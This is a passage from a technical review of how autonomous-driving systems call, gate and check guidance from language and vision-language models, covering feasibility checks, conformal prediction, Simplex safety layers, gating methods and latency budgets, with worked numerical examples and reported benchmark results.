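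If the controller simply refuses an impossible request, the model may keep repeating it. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda et al., 2025) therefore adds an intermediate optimisation problem that tries to make the request possible. It keeps the constraints of the current manoeuvre and adds a penalty for breaking those of the new one. If the model requests a move to the left and the gap is slightly too short, the controller can adjust the car's speed within its lane until the gap is long enough. After 50 unsuccessful steps, the controller returns to the old manoeuvre and reports the rejection to the model.

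In 30 simulated drives on a congested motorway, GPT-4o decided to change lanes 133 times. Nine of these decisions initially broke the constraints. The intermediate problem made seven of them possible, the controller rejected two, and the car never crashed. Without the intermediate problem, the controller rejected 17 requests and the car covered less ground. Atsuta and colleagues paused the simulation while GPT-4o answered, so these tests do not show whether the controller would catch stale guidance. Their feasibility check is also approximate. It tests the previous step's planned controls against the new constraints, and the optimiser penalises broken constraints heavily instead of strictly forbidding them.

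### Fixed limits and written rules

The simplest check is a fixed safe range. Atsuta and colleagues set minimum and maximum values for acceleration and steering, and a minimum distance to other cars. Such limits take almost no time to apply and work on any numerical guidance. If a model outputs a speed of 50 metres per second on a street with a limit of 14, the software can cut it to 14. But a range check cannot catch a value that is within the range but wrong for the situation. A speed cap of 3 metres per second would be dangerous on a clear motorway, but the range has to allow it because it is sensible beside a fallen tree.

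Writing the limit into the model's prompt is less reliable. GPT-4o made its nine unsafe decisions even though its prompt stated the safe distance. When Atsuta and colleagues removed that instruction, the controller had to assist 52 of 158 lane changes, but the car still did not crash.

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) measured how often a model follows such a rule. The system predicts the two seconds after each possible action, such as turning left or slowing down, and describes the consequences in words to a fast decision model, which picks an action. In simulated merging, these descriptions cut the collision rate from 26.0% to 2.4%. When the predictions simply assumed constant speeds, the rate was 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from showing the model any reasonable forecast.

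The model's instructions forbid it from choosing an action labelled dangerous when a safe one exists. It followed this rule in 98.7% of the decisions where the rule applied. At two decisions a second, the other 1.3% is one breach about every 38 seconds while the rule applies. Code that removed the options labelled dangerous would prevent these breaches, but it would also remove any that the forecast had mislabelled.

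### SafePath: a guarantee from conformal prediction

A feasibility check shows whether a path breaks a constraint, but not how far to trust a language model's choice among several feasible paths. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate.

In Doula and colleagues' system, one language model writes several candidate paths, and a second treats them as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. A path's score is 1 minus its probability, so a high score means low confidence. The researchers compute the score of the correct path in each of 5,000 calibration scenes. For an error rate of 10%, they set a threshold so that about 90% of those scores are at or below it. If the threshold is 0.85, the system keeps every path in a new scene that has a probability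 of at least 15%.

If one path remains, the car follows it. If several similar paths remain, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If the paths differ too much, or none remains, the system hands control to a human.

The guarantee is that the remaining set contains a safe path with at least the chosen probability, here 90%. It depends on several assumptions:

- The new scene must be exchangeable with the calibration scenes, roughly meaning that it comes from the same mix of driving. A long-tail case may not.
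- Every recorded path in the calibration data must be safe.
- The first model must have written a safe path, because no filter can find one in a list of unsafe paths. When Doula and colleagues tested the guarantee, they added the true path to the candidates, which removed this difficulty.

The 90% is also an average over all scenes, so the system could fail in every long-tail case and still meet the guarantee.

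Doula and colleagues also claim the same probability for the path the car finally drives. This does not follow, because a set that contains a safe path may also contain an unsafe one. The system judges similarity by comparing the paths' text, and the text for a path that clips the tree may be much like the text for one that just clears it. The count of predicted collisions would distinguish them only if the scene description includes the tree.

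The filter appears to help. In an open-loop nuScenes test with the permitted error rate set to 30%, adding it reduced the average collision rate from 0.20% to 0.13%. In simple closed-loop simulations, SafePath succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 73% for an earlier language-model planner. In both comparisons, Doula and colleagues chose a similarity threshold at which the system never called a human. With a stricter threshold, it called a human in 35% of cases, which would be impractical for a car that needs an answer within seconds.

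### Synergistic Simplex: a verified safety layer

Another approach, called a Simplex architecture, lets the learned software drive but allows a simpler, verified program to overrule it. Perception Simplex, an earlier version for cars, uses a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm to find obstacles without identifying them, and it stops the car if the learned software misses one. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. It is therefore guaranteed to detect a low tree trunk only at close range, which limits how fast the car can safely travel.

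*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes meant to make the safety layer's interventions less disruptive. First, when the safety layer detects an unsafe action, it sends the obstacle's location to the learned software and requests a new action. It brakes only if the new action also fails the check. Second, the safety layer uses the learned software's lane detection to identify which lane an obstacle is in. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores those further away.

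The proof of safety holds only if the sensors work, the lane detection is correct, the car stays below its maximum safe speed, and all obstacles are stationary or moving away. At the fallen tree, the proof would cover the trunk but not an oncoming van.

Because the new design relies on lane detection, it is also more likely to fail than Perception Simplex when both lane detection and the learned obstacle detection are faulty. If every fault has a 50% chance of passing from one component to the next, the model used by Bansal and colleagues puts the chance of a system failure at 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the new design and 75% with no safety layer. They accept the added risk because faulty lane detection is dangerous in either design.

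Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA by making the learned software miss an obstacle, with ten runs per setting. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned software alone crashed every time. Perception Simplex and the new design both prevented every crash, but the car never finished the route. With the obstacle in the next lane, where the car did not need to brake, it finished one run in ten under Perception Simplex and seven in ten under the new design. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept obstacle locations, so the researchers tested requests for a new action separately in nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

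The safety layer does not depend on how the learned software works, so it could also supervise a planner that takes guidance from a language model.

### When the model calls for braking and the planner does not

In most of these designs, the planner, the controller or a safety layer has final authority over the language model's guidance. SafePath is an exception, because language models both write the paths and largely determine which ones remain.

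The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the tree is 40 metres ahead but missing from the planner's object list. A vision-language model detects the tree and, after one second, outputs guidance to stop. The car is now 30 metres from the tree and can stop in 25 by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. It will stop if the guidance is a speed limit that the planner cannot exceed, but if the guidance is only a feature vector or a first guess at the path, the planner may override it and drive on.

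The planner's failure to brake is weak evidence that the road is clear, because the override is meant partly to catch objects the planner misses. A simple rule is to drive at the lower of the planner's speed and the model's. Under this rule, even a nonsensical answer from the model can only slow the car, not speed it up or move it off the planner's path.

The drawback is that the car will sometimes stop unnecessarily. If the model produces one answer a second and one in 1,000 wrongly triggers a stop, the car makes a needless stop about every 17 minutes. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or in front of a following car.

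Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The model mistakes a shadow for a tree, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. During the reaction time, the following car travels 30 metres, so its stopping distance is 30 metres longer than the first car's. The gap is only 20 metres, so the cars collide. If the first car brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, and the following driver still reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6, the gap stays above 16 metres.

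Limiting the model to gentle braking would therefore remove much of the rear-end risk. But from 20 metres per second, gentle braking takes 100 metres to stop the car, which is too far if the tree is real and close. Harder braking needs stronger evidence, such as a laser detection, and ideally a check on the car behind. Wang and colleagues' emergency braking system ignores that car. They justify this by saying that their car usually drives faster than the others, which would not be true in ordinary traffic. Simulations can also hide the rear-end risk, because following cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model react instantly.

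### When the planner brakes and the model calls for going

Now suppose the planner has detected the tree and stopped, and the model suggests passing on the left. The car must drive 25 metres in the opposite lane, which takes 5 seconds if it accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared. An oncoming van at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time, so the opposite lane must be clear for at least 75 metres, or 85 if the model's image is already a second old. If the model wrongly judges the lane to be clear, the car may collide head-on with the van.

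A mistaken suggestion to go can do much more harm than a mistaken suggestion to stop, so any suggestion to go should need separate confirmation. None of the checks above is enough on its own. A speed range would allow the detour whether or not a van was coming. SafePath's probability is an average over many scenes, and the proof for Synergistic Simplex excludes oncoming traffic. A feasibility check is more useful because the controller can test the detour against the van's predicted movement. However, this works only if the perception software has detected the van.

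If the model can never overrule the planner's braking, this danger is avoided, but the car waits behind the tree until someone removes it. A less restrictive design would let the model propose the detour without loosening any distance limit. The planner would draw the path, and the controller would reject it unless current sensor data showed enough clear road.

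## When should the planner call the model, and when should it ignore it?

The gate determines whether the planner calls the model, while a controller or safety layer can reject the model's guidance after it arrives. A call is worth making only if the car would drive better with the model's answer than without it. No gate can measure that difference in advance, so designers instead rely on the time since the last call, the difficulty of the scene, the planner's own uncertainty, or a prediction learned from past drives.

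### Calling at a fixed interval

The simplest gate calls the model once every fixed number of frames, where a frame is one planning step, usually a tenth of a second. Because its timing doesn't depend on the scene, it works even when the planner has missed a hazard, but its calls rarely come when they are needed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and calls the model every five seconds. The fallen tree comes into view 40 metres ahead. The car covers 10 metres during the second the model takes to answer, and needs another 25 metres to brake gently. The call must therefore begin while the car is still at least 35 metres from the tree, which means within half a second of the tree coming into view. The chance that a call falls in that half-second is 10%.

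*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested calling the language model every five seconds in the CARLA simulator. The 110-metre route had two groups of unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and a trash can. The calls helped the car past the first group, but it took an unnecessary detour at the second. Other calls came where the model's answer made no difference to the car's path.

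### Estimating how difficult the scene is

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMPlanner*, vary the interval with the difficulty of the scene. Their system resembles AsyncDriver, but its language model also receives camera images. They built two versions of the gate, both of which sort scenes into five grades:

- The learned version is a small image network. Tang and colleagues asked Gemini to grade about 7,500 sets of camera images and trained the network on 70% of them.
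- The rule-based version adds up the number and closeness of vehicles and pedestrians, the number of lanes, the car's speed and acceleration, and its distance from the next junction or turn.

Each grade has its own interval. In the most frequent setting, the five intervals run from 10 to 90 frames, or one to nine seconds. The table shows the open-loop scores on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios.

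| When the model runs | Average frames between calls | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Never (GameFormer alone) | – | 76.22 |
| Fixed interval | 20 | 76.17 |
| Fixed interval | 60 | 76.16 |
| Learned difficulty, three settings | 29, 41 and 91 | 76.50, 76.16 and 76.16 |
| Rule-based difficulty, three settings | 14, 51 and 70 | 76.47, 76.13 and 76.00 |
| Every frame | 1 | 76.54 |

Four of the six difficulty settings scored below the planner with no language model. But calling the model at every frame added only 0.32 points, so there was little gain for a good gate to preserve. The test was also only open-loop.

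The closed-loop results for VLMPlanner don't measure the gate's effect. nuPlan supplies camera images only for the first frame of a closed-loop test, so Tang and colleagues had each system plan once and then follow that path for eight seconds, with no role for the gate after the first frame.

A difficulty gate can also fail because the model does not necessarily help in difficult scenes. The rules grade a busy junction as hard because it has many vehicles, several lanes and a turn, but a planner trained on plenty of junctions may cope well. The rules would grade the scene with the fallen tree as easy because it is a quiet two-lane street with no junction nearby. The image network could recognise the tree, but only if it learned from Gemini's grades that such objects matter.

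### Asking whether the planner is uncertain

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FASIONAD*, call the slow model when the fast planner is unsure of its own path. The planner proposes many paths, and a reward model scores each one for safety, comfort, efficiency and economy. The system treats the true reward r as a random quantity around the predicted reward μ, with a Laplace distribution:

p(r) = exp(−|r − μ| / b) / 2b

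The scale b measures the uncertainty. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.8, and any reward below 0.5 would mean a bad path. The chance of a bad path is about 0.1% if b is 0.05, but 18% if b is 0.3. The system keeps the fast path only if the predicted reward is above a threshold and the uncertainty is low. Otherwise, it calls a vision-language model.

In the later version, *FASIONAD++*, Qian, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared this gate with running the slow model asynchronously, regardless of uncertainty. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, the gate reduced the share of cases that used the slow model from 23.08% to 8.74%. The collision rate stayed at 0.18%, and the average displacement error rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69 metres. The closed-loop test in CARLA does not show whether the calls help, because it has no result for the same fast planner alone.

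The main danger is that the planner is confident but wrong. If its perception misses the fallen tree, the road appears empty, and driving straight on gets a high predicted reward with little uncertainty. The gate then doesn't call the model, even though the override is meant for cases like this. *LLM-Assist*'s score threshold would have the same weakness on a real car, since its simulation can only include objects the car has detected.

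The opposite mistake is to call the model about something that does not matter. A detector may be unsure whether a distant object is a bin or a bollard, but if the object is well away from the road, the answer won't change the path. SIGMA, the system that Chen, Wang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid such calls by estimating how much the plan would improve if the uncertainty went away:

expected planning gain = average of (J_now − J_resolved) / J_now

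J_now is the cost of the best plan when the car adds a safety margin around every uncertain obstacle. To estimate J_resolved, the system samples many possible sets of true obstacle positions, replans for each set and averages the costs. If J_now is 100 and three samples give costs of 100, 70 and 70, J_resolved is 80 and the expected gain is 20%. SIGMA calls the model only if this gain exceeds the costs of the call and the delay by a set amount, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

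On the CARLA route, SIGMA called the model twice and the car finished in 22.4 seconds. With calls at a fixed interval, the car took 24.1 seconds and needed four calls. With no calls, it took 25.9 seconds.

SIGMA still doesn't account for objects the car fails to detect. The draws only move obstacles that the car has already detected, so an undetected tree adds nothing to the expected gain. The calculation also mostly measures how much easier the driving could become, so it suits a car taking a needlessly wide detour better than one about to hit something.

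### Learning when the model helps

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, train a gate on a direct comparison. At each training step, the planner produces one path with the language model's features and one without them, and the system measures how far each path is from the recorded one. The gate's choice π is 1 for a call and 0 for no call, and training minimises

π × (L_with + γ) + (1 − π) × L_without, where γ = max(d − (L_without − L_with), 0).

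L_with and L_without are the path errors with and without the model. The penalty γ discourages calls that bring little improvement, and Zhang and colleagues set the margin d to 0.3. Training favours a call whenever the improvement exceeds d/2, or 0.15, although they describe the gate as calling the model only when the improvement is at least d. For example, if the error is 1.0 without the model and 0.8 with it, the improvement is 0.2 and γ is 0.1. The error plus the penalty is then 0.9, which is still less than the error without the call.

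The recorded path is not available on the road, so a small network predicts from the current scene whether calling the language model would help. The network's confidence score, between 0 and 1, also scales the language model's features before they reach the planner.

In closed-loop CARLA tests on short routes, this gate called the model at 28% of steps and drove about as well as a system that called it at every step. It scored 5.6% higher than calling the model at fixed intervals with a similar number of calls. Scaling the model's influence also raised the driving score, from 66.4 when its features always had full weight to 70.6 with the adaptive weight, according to the supplement to *AdaDrive*. The gain came from completing more of the route, 85.3% instead of 74.2%, but the infraction score fell from 0.85 to 0.81, which means more or worse traffic violations.

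The gate calls the model mostly at turns and junctions, and far too often for these results to show that it recognises long-tail cases. The benchmark also gives directions in free text, such as an instruction to turn right at the next traffic signal, so some of the benefit may come from understanding these directions. The training signal has the same weaknesses as displacement error, such as penalising a safe stop where the human drove on.

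### ASSCG: query, reuse or drop

The gates above mainly determine when to call the model. ASSCG, from Ang and colleagues, also determines whether to trust the latest answer. They added it to AsyncDriver, leaving the planner and the language model unchanged. At every frame, the gate makes one of three choices:

- **Query:** call the language model and store its new guidance.
- **Reuse:** give the planner the stored guidance again.
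- **Drop:** give the planner a vector of zeros, so that it drives without guidance.

The first frame always triggers a query because there is no stored guidance to reuse yet. After that, the gate has three inputs: a summary of the planner's encoded scene, the similarity between this summary and the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. A small recurrent network (RWKV) combines them with its memory of earlier frames. The scene summary comes from the planner's own map and object tracks, so ASSCG can't detect a tree that the planner has missed.

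In the first of two training stages, Ang and colleagues ran 60 training scenes from each of nuPlan's 14 scenario types under eight fixed schedules. Seven queried the model every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 frames, and the eighth never queried it. For each scene, the gate learned to copy the schedule with the highest closed-loop score. This stage gives the gate a reasonable starting point but cannot teach it to change its behaviour partway through a scene, for example by dropping guidance that has just become harmful.

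The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the gate learns from the results of its own choices. Ang and colleagues ran each training scene ten times with some randomness in the choices, then adjusted the gate to favour those with higher rewards. The reward at frame t is

r_t = 0.99 × Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t − 0.001 × (1 for a query, otherwise 0).

Φ is a running version of the nuPlan score, between 0 and 1. It leaves out progress along the route, which the system adds at the end. Rewarding the change in Φ gives the gate feedback at every frame on whether the driving has become better or worse, instead of only at the final score. The penalty of 0.001 per query equals 0.1 points on the usual 100-point scale, so querying at all 150 frames of a 15-second scenario would carry a penalty of up to 15 points.

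The penalty for querying the model mostly affects how often the gate queries it. Halving the penalty led the gate to query about every second frame, with almost the same score. When the penalty was doubled, the gate queried about every eighth frame and the score fell by 1.7 points. The second stage of training raised the score from 66.21 to 67.28.

### The Hard20 results

The table shows the closed-loop results on Hard20 with reactive traffic. Ang and colleagues measured the time per frame, averaged over all frames, on a single A30 graphics processor.

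| Planner | Score | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| GameFormer (no language model) | 62.05 | – |
| Random choices in ASSCG's proportions | 62.79 | – |
| One query, then always reuse | 63.71 | – |
| PDM-Closed (no language model) | 64.18 | – |
| AsyncDriver, query every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 |
| AsyncDriver, query every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 |
| ASSCG without the drop option | 66.71 | – |
| ASSCG | 67.28 | 0.32 |

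ASSCG queries the language model on about 19% of frames, almost as often as the schedule that queries every fifth frame, but scores 3.01 points higher. Most of this gain comes from better timing, since the gate still scores 66.71 without the option to drop guidance. The random control supports this explanation, because making the same mix of choices at random moments scores only slightly higher than using no language model.

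The gate's average interval between queries also varies widely by scenario type, from 3 frames in one type to 29 in another. Adding the planner's confidence as an input changed the score by only 0.05 points. Ang and colleagues suggest that confidence might be more useful with a planner that does not already average its candidate paths by probability.

The gains are modest. Hard20 has 279 scenarios, so turning about six complete failures into perfect drives would produce the same 2.28-point gain over AsyncDriver, and turning fewer than two would match the gain from the drop option. AsyncDriver with PDM's scorer had already reached 67.48. On Val14, a larger set of ordinary scenarios, ASSCG raised AsyncDriver's score from 75.41 to 77.78, but PDM-Closed scores about 92 on ordinary nuPlan driving.

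Ang and colleagues' table also lists VLMPlanner at 66.66, but that score comes from a test in which each system plans only once. PDM-Closed scores 42.16 in that test and 64.18 in the test used here, so VLMPlanner's result does not belong in the same ranking.

### When calling the model makes driving worse

Ang and colleagues define a failure interval as a stretch of time in which calling the model lowers performance by more than a small tolerance τ:

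J(call at t) − J(no call at t) < −τ

J combines safety and efficiency. Measuring how much a call to the model changes J requires running the same moment twice, with and without the call, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road. In a real car, the gate that decides whether to call the model has to predict the change.

In one example on a straight road, AsyncDriver queried the model at every frame and crashed, while ASSCG queried it only at frames 0, 22 and 89 and avoided the crash. Ang and colleagues identify frames 25 to 40 as a failure interval and suggest that such intervals arise when the model estimates a distance wrongly, hallucinates something behind an obstruction or misinterprets a local traffic rule.

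The averages also show signs of harm, so the evidence is not limited to a single example. In five of the 14 scenario types, AsyncDriver scored lower than GameFormer, the planner it is built on. The largest drop, from 77.24 to 64.86, was in setting off straight across a junction with traffic lights. ASSCG recovered part of this loss, scoring 73.00. Each type has only about 20 scenarios, so two or three failures could explain the drop. AsyncDriver's extra training may also be partly responsible.

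The comparison of fixed schedules is weaker evidence. In one scenario type, driving with high sideways acceleration, never calling the model scored highest of the eight schedules, at 63.02. But calling it at every frame scored 62.89, and a difference of 0.13 points over 20 scenarios means very little. GameFormer alone scores 49.03 on this type, so the run without calls probably used the planner retrained for AsyncDriver. If so, the retraining accounts for the improvement on this type, and the model's guidance added nothing.

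A language model can improve a planner's average performance over whole routes and still do harm at particular moments. Zhang and colleagues' claim that involving the model "consistently enhances performance" is therefore compatible with the idea of failure intervals. AdaDrive also gets better results when it reduces the model's influence, which suggests that full influence is sometimes too much.

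ASSCG can also choose between two complete planners. On NavHard, a difficult version of NAVSIM, Ang and colleagues compared a planner that uses a vision-language model with a similar one that uses only an image network. The image-only planner scored 27.1 and the vision-language planner scored 26.2. A gate that picked one of them for each scene scored 28.0, so the vision-language planner appears to have been better in some scenes despite its lower average.

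None of this shows that the helpful component has to be a language model. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that they test when to use the slow branch of an existing system, and do not prove that language reasoning is necessary. In *DRIFT*, Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a language model's internal features, so that the planner can use features from either one. On Bench2Drive, the system achieved a driving score of 95.97 with the imitation alone and 97.03 when it also called the language model at a chosen rate. Most of the performance was available without calling the language model while driving, although the language model had played a part in training.

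### How much authority a call can carry

As shown earlier, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate makes mostly unnecessary calls, and cutting the rate to 1% does not solve the problem. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 needs the model's help, and the gate catches 95% of these frames. In a million frames, it makes 95 justified calls and 9,999 unnecessary ones, so fewer than 1 call in 100 is justified. At ten frames per second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. For half of its calls to be justified, the gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500.

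Current detectors are far from that. SIGMA first flags any object that its detector does not recognise with enough confidence. On test images, this step flagged 61% of objects of unfamiliar types and 11% of familiar ones. If ten familiar objects are in view and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 69%. The planning-gain calculation then has to remove most of these false flags.

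A call is therefore very weak evidence that the planner is wrong, and should not by itself give the model much authority. Suppose the model can replace the planner's path, and its answers prevent a crash in half of the 95 justified calls, or about 47 times. If 1 in 200 of its answers to false alarms causes a crash, it causes 50 crashes, which is more than it prevents.

If the model can only reduce the car's speed, most of its wrong answers will slow the car needlessly rather than cause a crash. But slowing down will not prevent every crash that changing the path could.

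Giving the model more authority requires a separate check on its answer. A check that rejected nine in ten of the dangerous paths and none of the useful ones would reduce the 50 crashes to five. The gate's confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. In AdaDrive, the same score triggers the call and sets how strongly the model influences the path, so a false alarm with a high score also gives the model a strong influence.

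SIGMA separates the decision to call the model from the decision to use its output. A successful call produces a proposed path, which the controller adopts only if it arrives in time, fits the car's current position, stays on the drivable area and satisfies the controller's constraints. These checks can reject a late or impossible path, but they will accept a feasible detour around a hazard that does not exist.

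## How much delay can an override tolerate?

A language model can prevent a crash only if its answer arrives while the car still has room to brake. Suppose a hazard becomes visible at distance D, the car travels at speed v, and t seconds pass before the brakes act. The brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car covers v × t during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so it stops in time if

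D ≥ v × t + v² / 2a, which means t ≤ D / v − v / 2a.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 16 metres. If the hazard becomes visible at 60 metres, the car covers the other 44 metres in about 3.2 seconds. The camera, the gate, the language model, any check on its answer and the build-up of brake pressure must all fit into that time.

| Total delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Highest speed at which the car can stop within 60 m |
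|---|---|---|
| 0.175 s | 2.4 m | 93 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 11 m | 81 km/h |
| 4.9 s | 68 m | 37 km/h |

The first delay is typical of a compact model on a recent in-car chip, and the second is AsyncDriver's time per frame when it queries its language model every frame. The third is the median for the fastest general-purpose model in a test on a real car. With the third delay, the car reaches the hazard before the answer arrives. The 4.13-second decision step in Agentic Fast-Slow Planning is also too slow.

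The delay budget depends heavily on speed and braking. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres to stop, which leaves only 0.85 seconds for everything else. At 100 km/h, even hard braking takes 64 metres, which is more than the distance to the hazard, so no model could answer fast enough. Even a slightly late answer leaves the car much less room to slow down. If the total delay is 4 seconds instead of 3.2, the car hits the hazard at 43 km/h.

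### Which delay counts

The delay that matters for an override is how long the language model takes to respond when a hazard triggers a call, and an average over all frames can understate it. ASSCG averages 0.32 seconds per frame, more than three times the simulation step of 0.1 seconds, but a frame that queries the language model takes closer to 0.8 seconds.

A system's median delay can fall while its mean delay rises, so the median alone can be misleading. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that coordinates existing driving models and skips their computation on most steps. With a driving model called AutoMoT, it cut the median delay from 171 to 107 milliseconds but raised the mean from 139 to 155, because periodic calls to a vision-language model made the slowest steps slower.

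Calls to the same model also vary. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre when a rule-based checker has rejected all of a learned planner's paths. The researchers replayed 20 such requests through three models:

| Model | Where it ran | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Remote | 4.36 s | 6.82 s |
| Opus 5 | Remote | 4.69 s | 6.39 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Local | 8.89 s | 9.68 s |

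A car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in the time that separates Astra's median delay from its 95th percentile. With 20 requests, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest, so it is a poor guide to a delay that occurs once in 10,000 calls.

The local model was the slowest, even though the times for the two remote models include the network. It ran on a shared graphics processor without some optional accelerations, so the comparison doesn't show that remote models are generally faster. But slow local hardware can outweigh the time saved by avoiding the network. A lost connection can delay a remote model's answer indefinitely, so a car that relies on a remote model needs a deadline after which it acts without the answer.

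A usable decision takes longer to arrive than the first output, because writing the answer can take most of the delay, as it did for Tian and colleagues' small model. The planner can brake before the model finishes writing if the answer begins with "stop", but not if the reasoning comes first.

Putting the decision first can make it less accurate, because the model cannot use written reasoning to reach it. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether various unusual sights required an air taxi to abandon its flight plan. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when it answered with a single token and 90% when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised the share of real hazards it caught from 65% to 89%. But in the timing test, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer with reasoning.

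### DrivingBench: general-purpose models in a real car

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. The September 2026 tests had no underlying planner, so they measure how quickly a model can drive by itself, not how well it can override other software.

Each model could request camera images, stop the car, or set a steering angle, a speed and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. The car kept moving while the model generated its next command, and braked if the current command ran out first. The software limited the speed to 3.5 metres per second, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

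Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation. The time in the table runs from the model's previous tool call to its motion command, so it includes delays from the model's thinking, the agent software and the network, but not the car's response time.

| Model | Median time to a motion command | Share of the course completed, by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 4.9 s | 49%, 100% |
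| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.4 s | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12.5 s | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 22.2 s | 9%, 10%, 45% |

Astra's successful attempt took 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Its car moved a median of about 4 metres between the camera capturing the latest image and the car accepting the command. After its first attempt failed, Astra attributed the failure partly to the delay, because its strong steering correction had begun after much of the available space was gone. On the second attempt, it requested only 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, below walking pace, and checked the camera images 33 times, compared with 13 on the first.

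Delay alone doesn't explain the ranking. Sol responded almost as fast as Astra but never got past the first turn, while Fable was the slowest to respond and came second. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on.

Fable coped with long delays by letting its commands expire and thinking while the car stood still. The car was moving for only 27% of Fable's third attempt. On its second attempt, Fable once acted on an image that was 55 seconds old, but the car had moved 2.1 metres since the image was taken. Grok's last command on its second attempt was based on an image 17 seconds old, but the car had rolled 7.4 metres, and the safety driver soon had to brake. The age of an image therefore matters less than how much the scene has changed since it was taken, and in traffic the scene changes even when the car is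 standing still.

Stopping the car while Astra reasoned also made the steering respond more slowly. The steering motor worked only once the car was rolling, so the wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a turn from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. The car's hardware can add a delay about as long as Astra's.

The course results can't reliably rank the models, because they come from one conversation per model and each attempt could benefit from earlier ones. The timings are somewhat more reliable because they cover 64 commands, 32 of them from Astra. AutoAgent0's median for Astra is also similar, though it comes from a different task and a lower reasoning setting.

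### Models built for cars

Companies that build models for cars report much shorter delays. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a vision-language-action model with 2 billion parameters. The post's AI-generated summary gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera images to a finished path on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's in-car computer. This is NVIDIA's own figure. At 50 km/h, the car covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time.

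The figure excludes the time the steering and brakes take to respond, and the range of 160 to 190 milliseconds is not a guaranteed maximum. The model writes out its reasoning only in cases it identifies as needing it, so the delay is likely to be longest in the unusual cases that matter most for an override. A delay several times as long would still fit within the 3.2-second budget.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has introduced TuringPAI, which is meant to run its vision-language-action model in real time on NVIDIA's older Orin chips. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the company claims up to a 40-fold improvement in inference performance. The article gives no delay in milliseconds, but Sia writes that conventional vision-language models need several seconds per run on an Orin-X. If such a run took 4 seconds, a 40-fold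 speedup would reduce it to a tenth of a second, but Sia does not say that XPeng used a conventional model as its baseline.

These models are fast partly because they are small, so they may lack some of the general knowledge that motivates an override. NVIDIA describes its other Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers that developers can use to train compact student models for the car. A delay figure doesn't show how much of the teacher's knowledge the student keeps.

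Other tests suggest that larger models have better judgement. In Sinha and colleagues' air-taxi test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was right only 52% of the time, close to guessing. That model is old, but AutoAgent0 found a smaller difference in the same direction with recent models. On Fail2Drive, a set of difficult routes in the CARLA simulator, the system scored 78.3 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 82.6 with GPT-6 Astra, which also had fewer collisions. The simulator paused while each model responded, so Qwen's longer delay did not cause the difference.

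### Simulators that wait for the model

Many published scores don't account for delay. Under the standard Bench2Drive rules, the CARLA simulator waits for each decision before it moves the traffic. NAVSIM and nuPlan also wait, and on nuPlan, ASSCG takes longer to compute than one simulation step.

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay that this hides. Their system combines a fast planner with a slow video model that predicts how the scene will develop. It does not use a language model to reason. They ran it on Bench2Drive's 220 routes three times for each setting. During the added delay, the simulated traffic kept moving and the car held its previous steering, throttle and brake commands.

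| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard rules) | 80.30 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 s | 75.62 | 52.1% |
| 0.5 s | 50.24 | 16.7% |
| 1 s | 11.32 | 0.9% |

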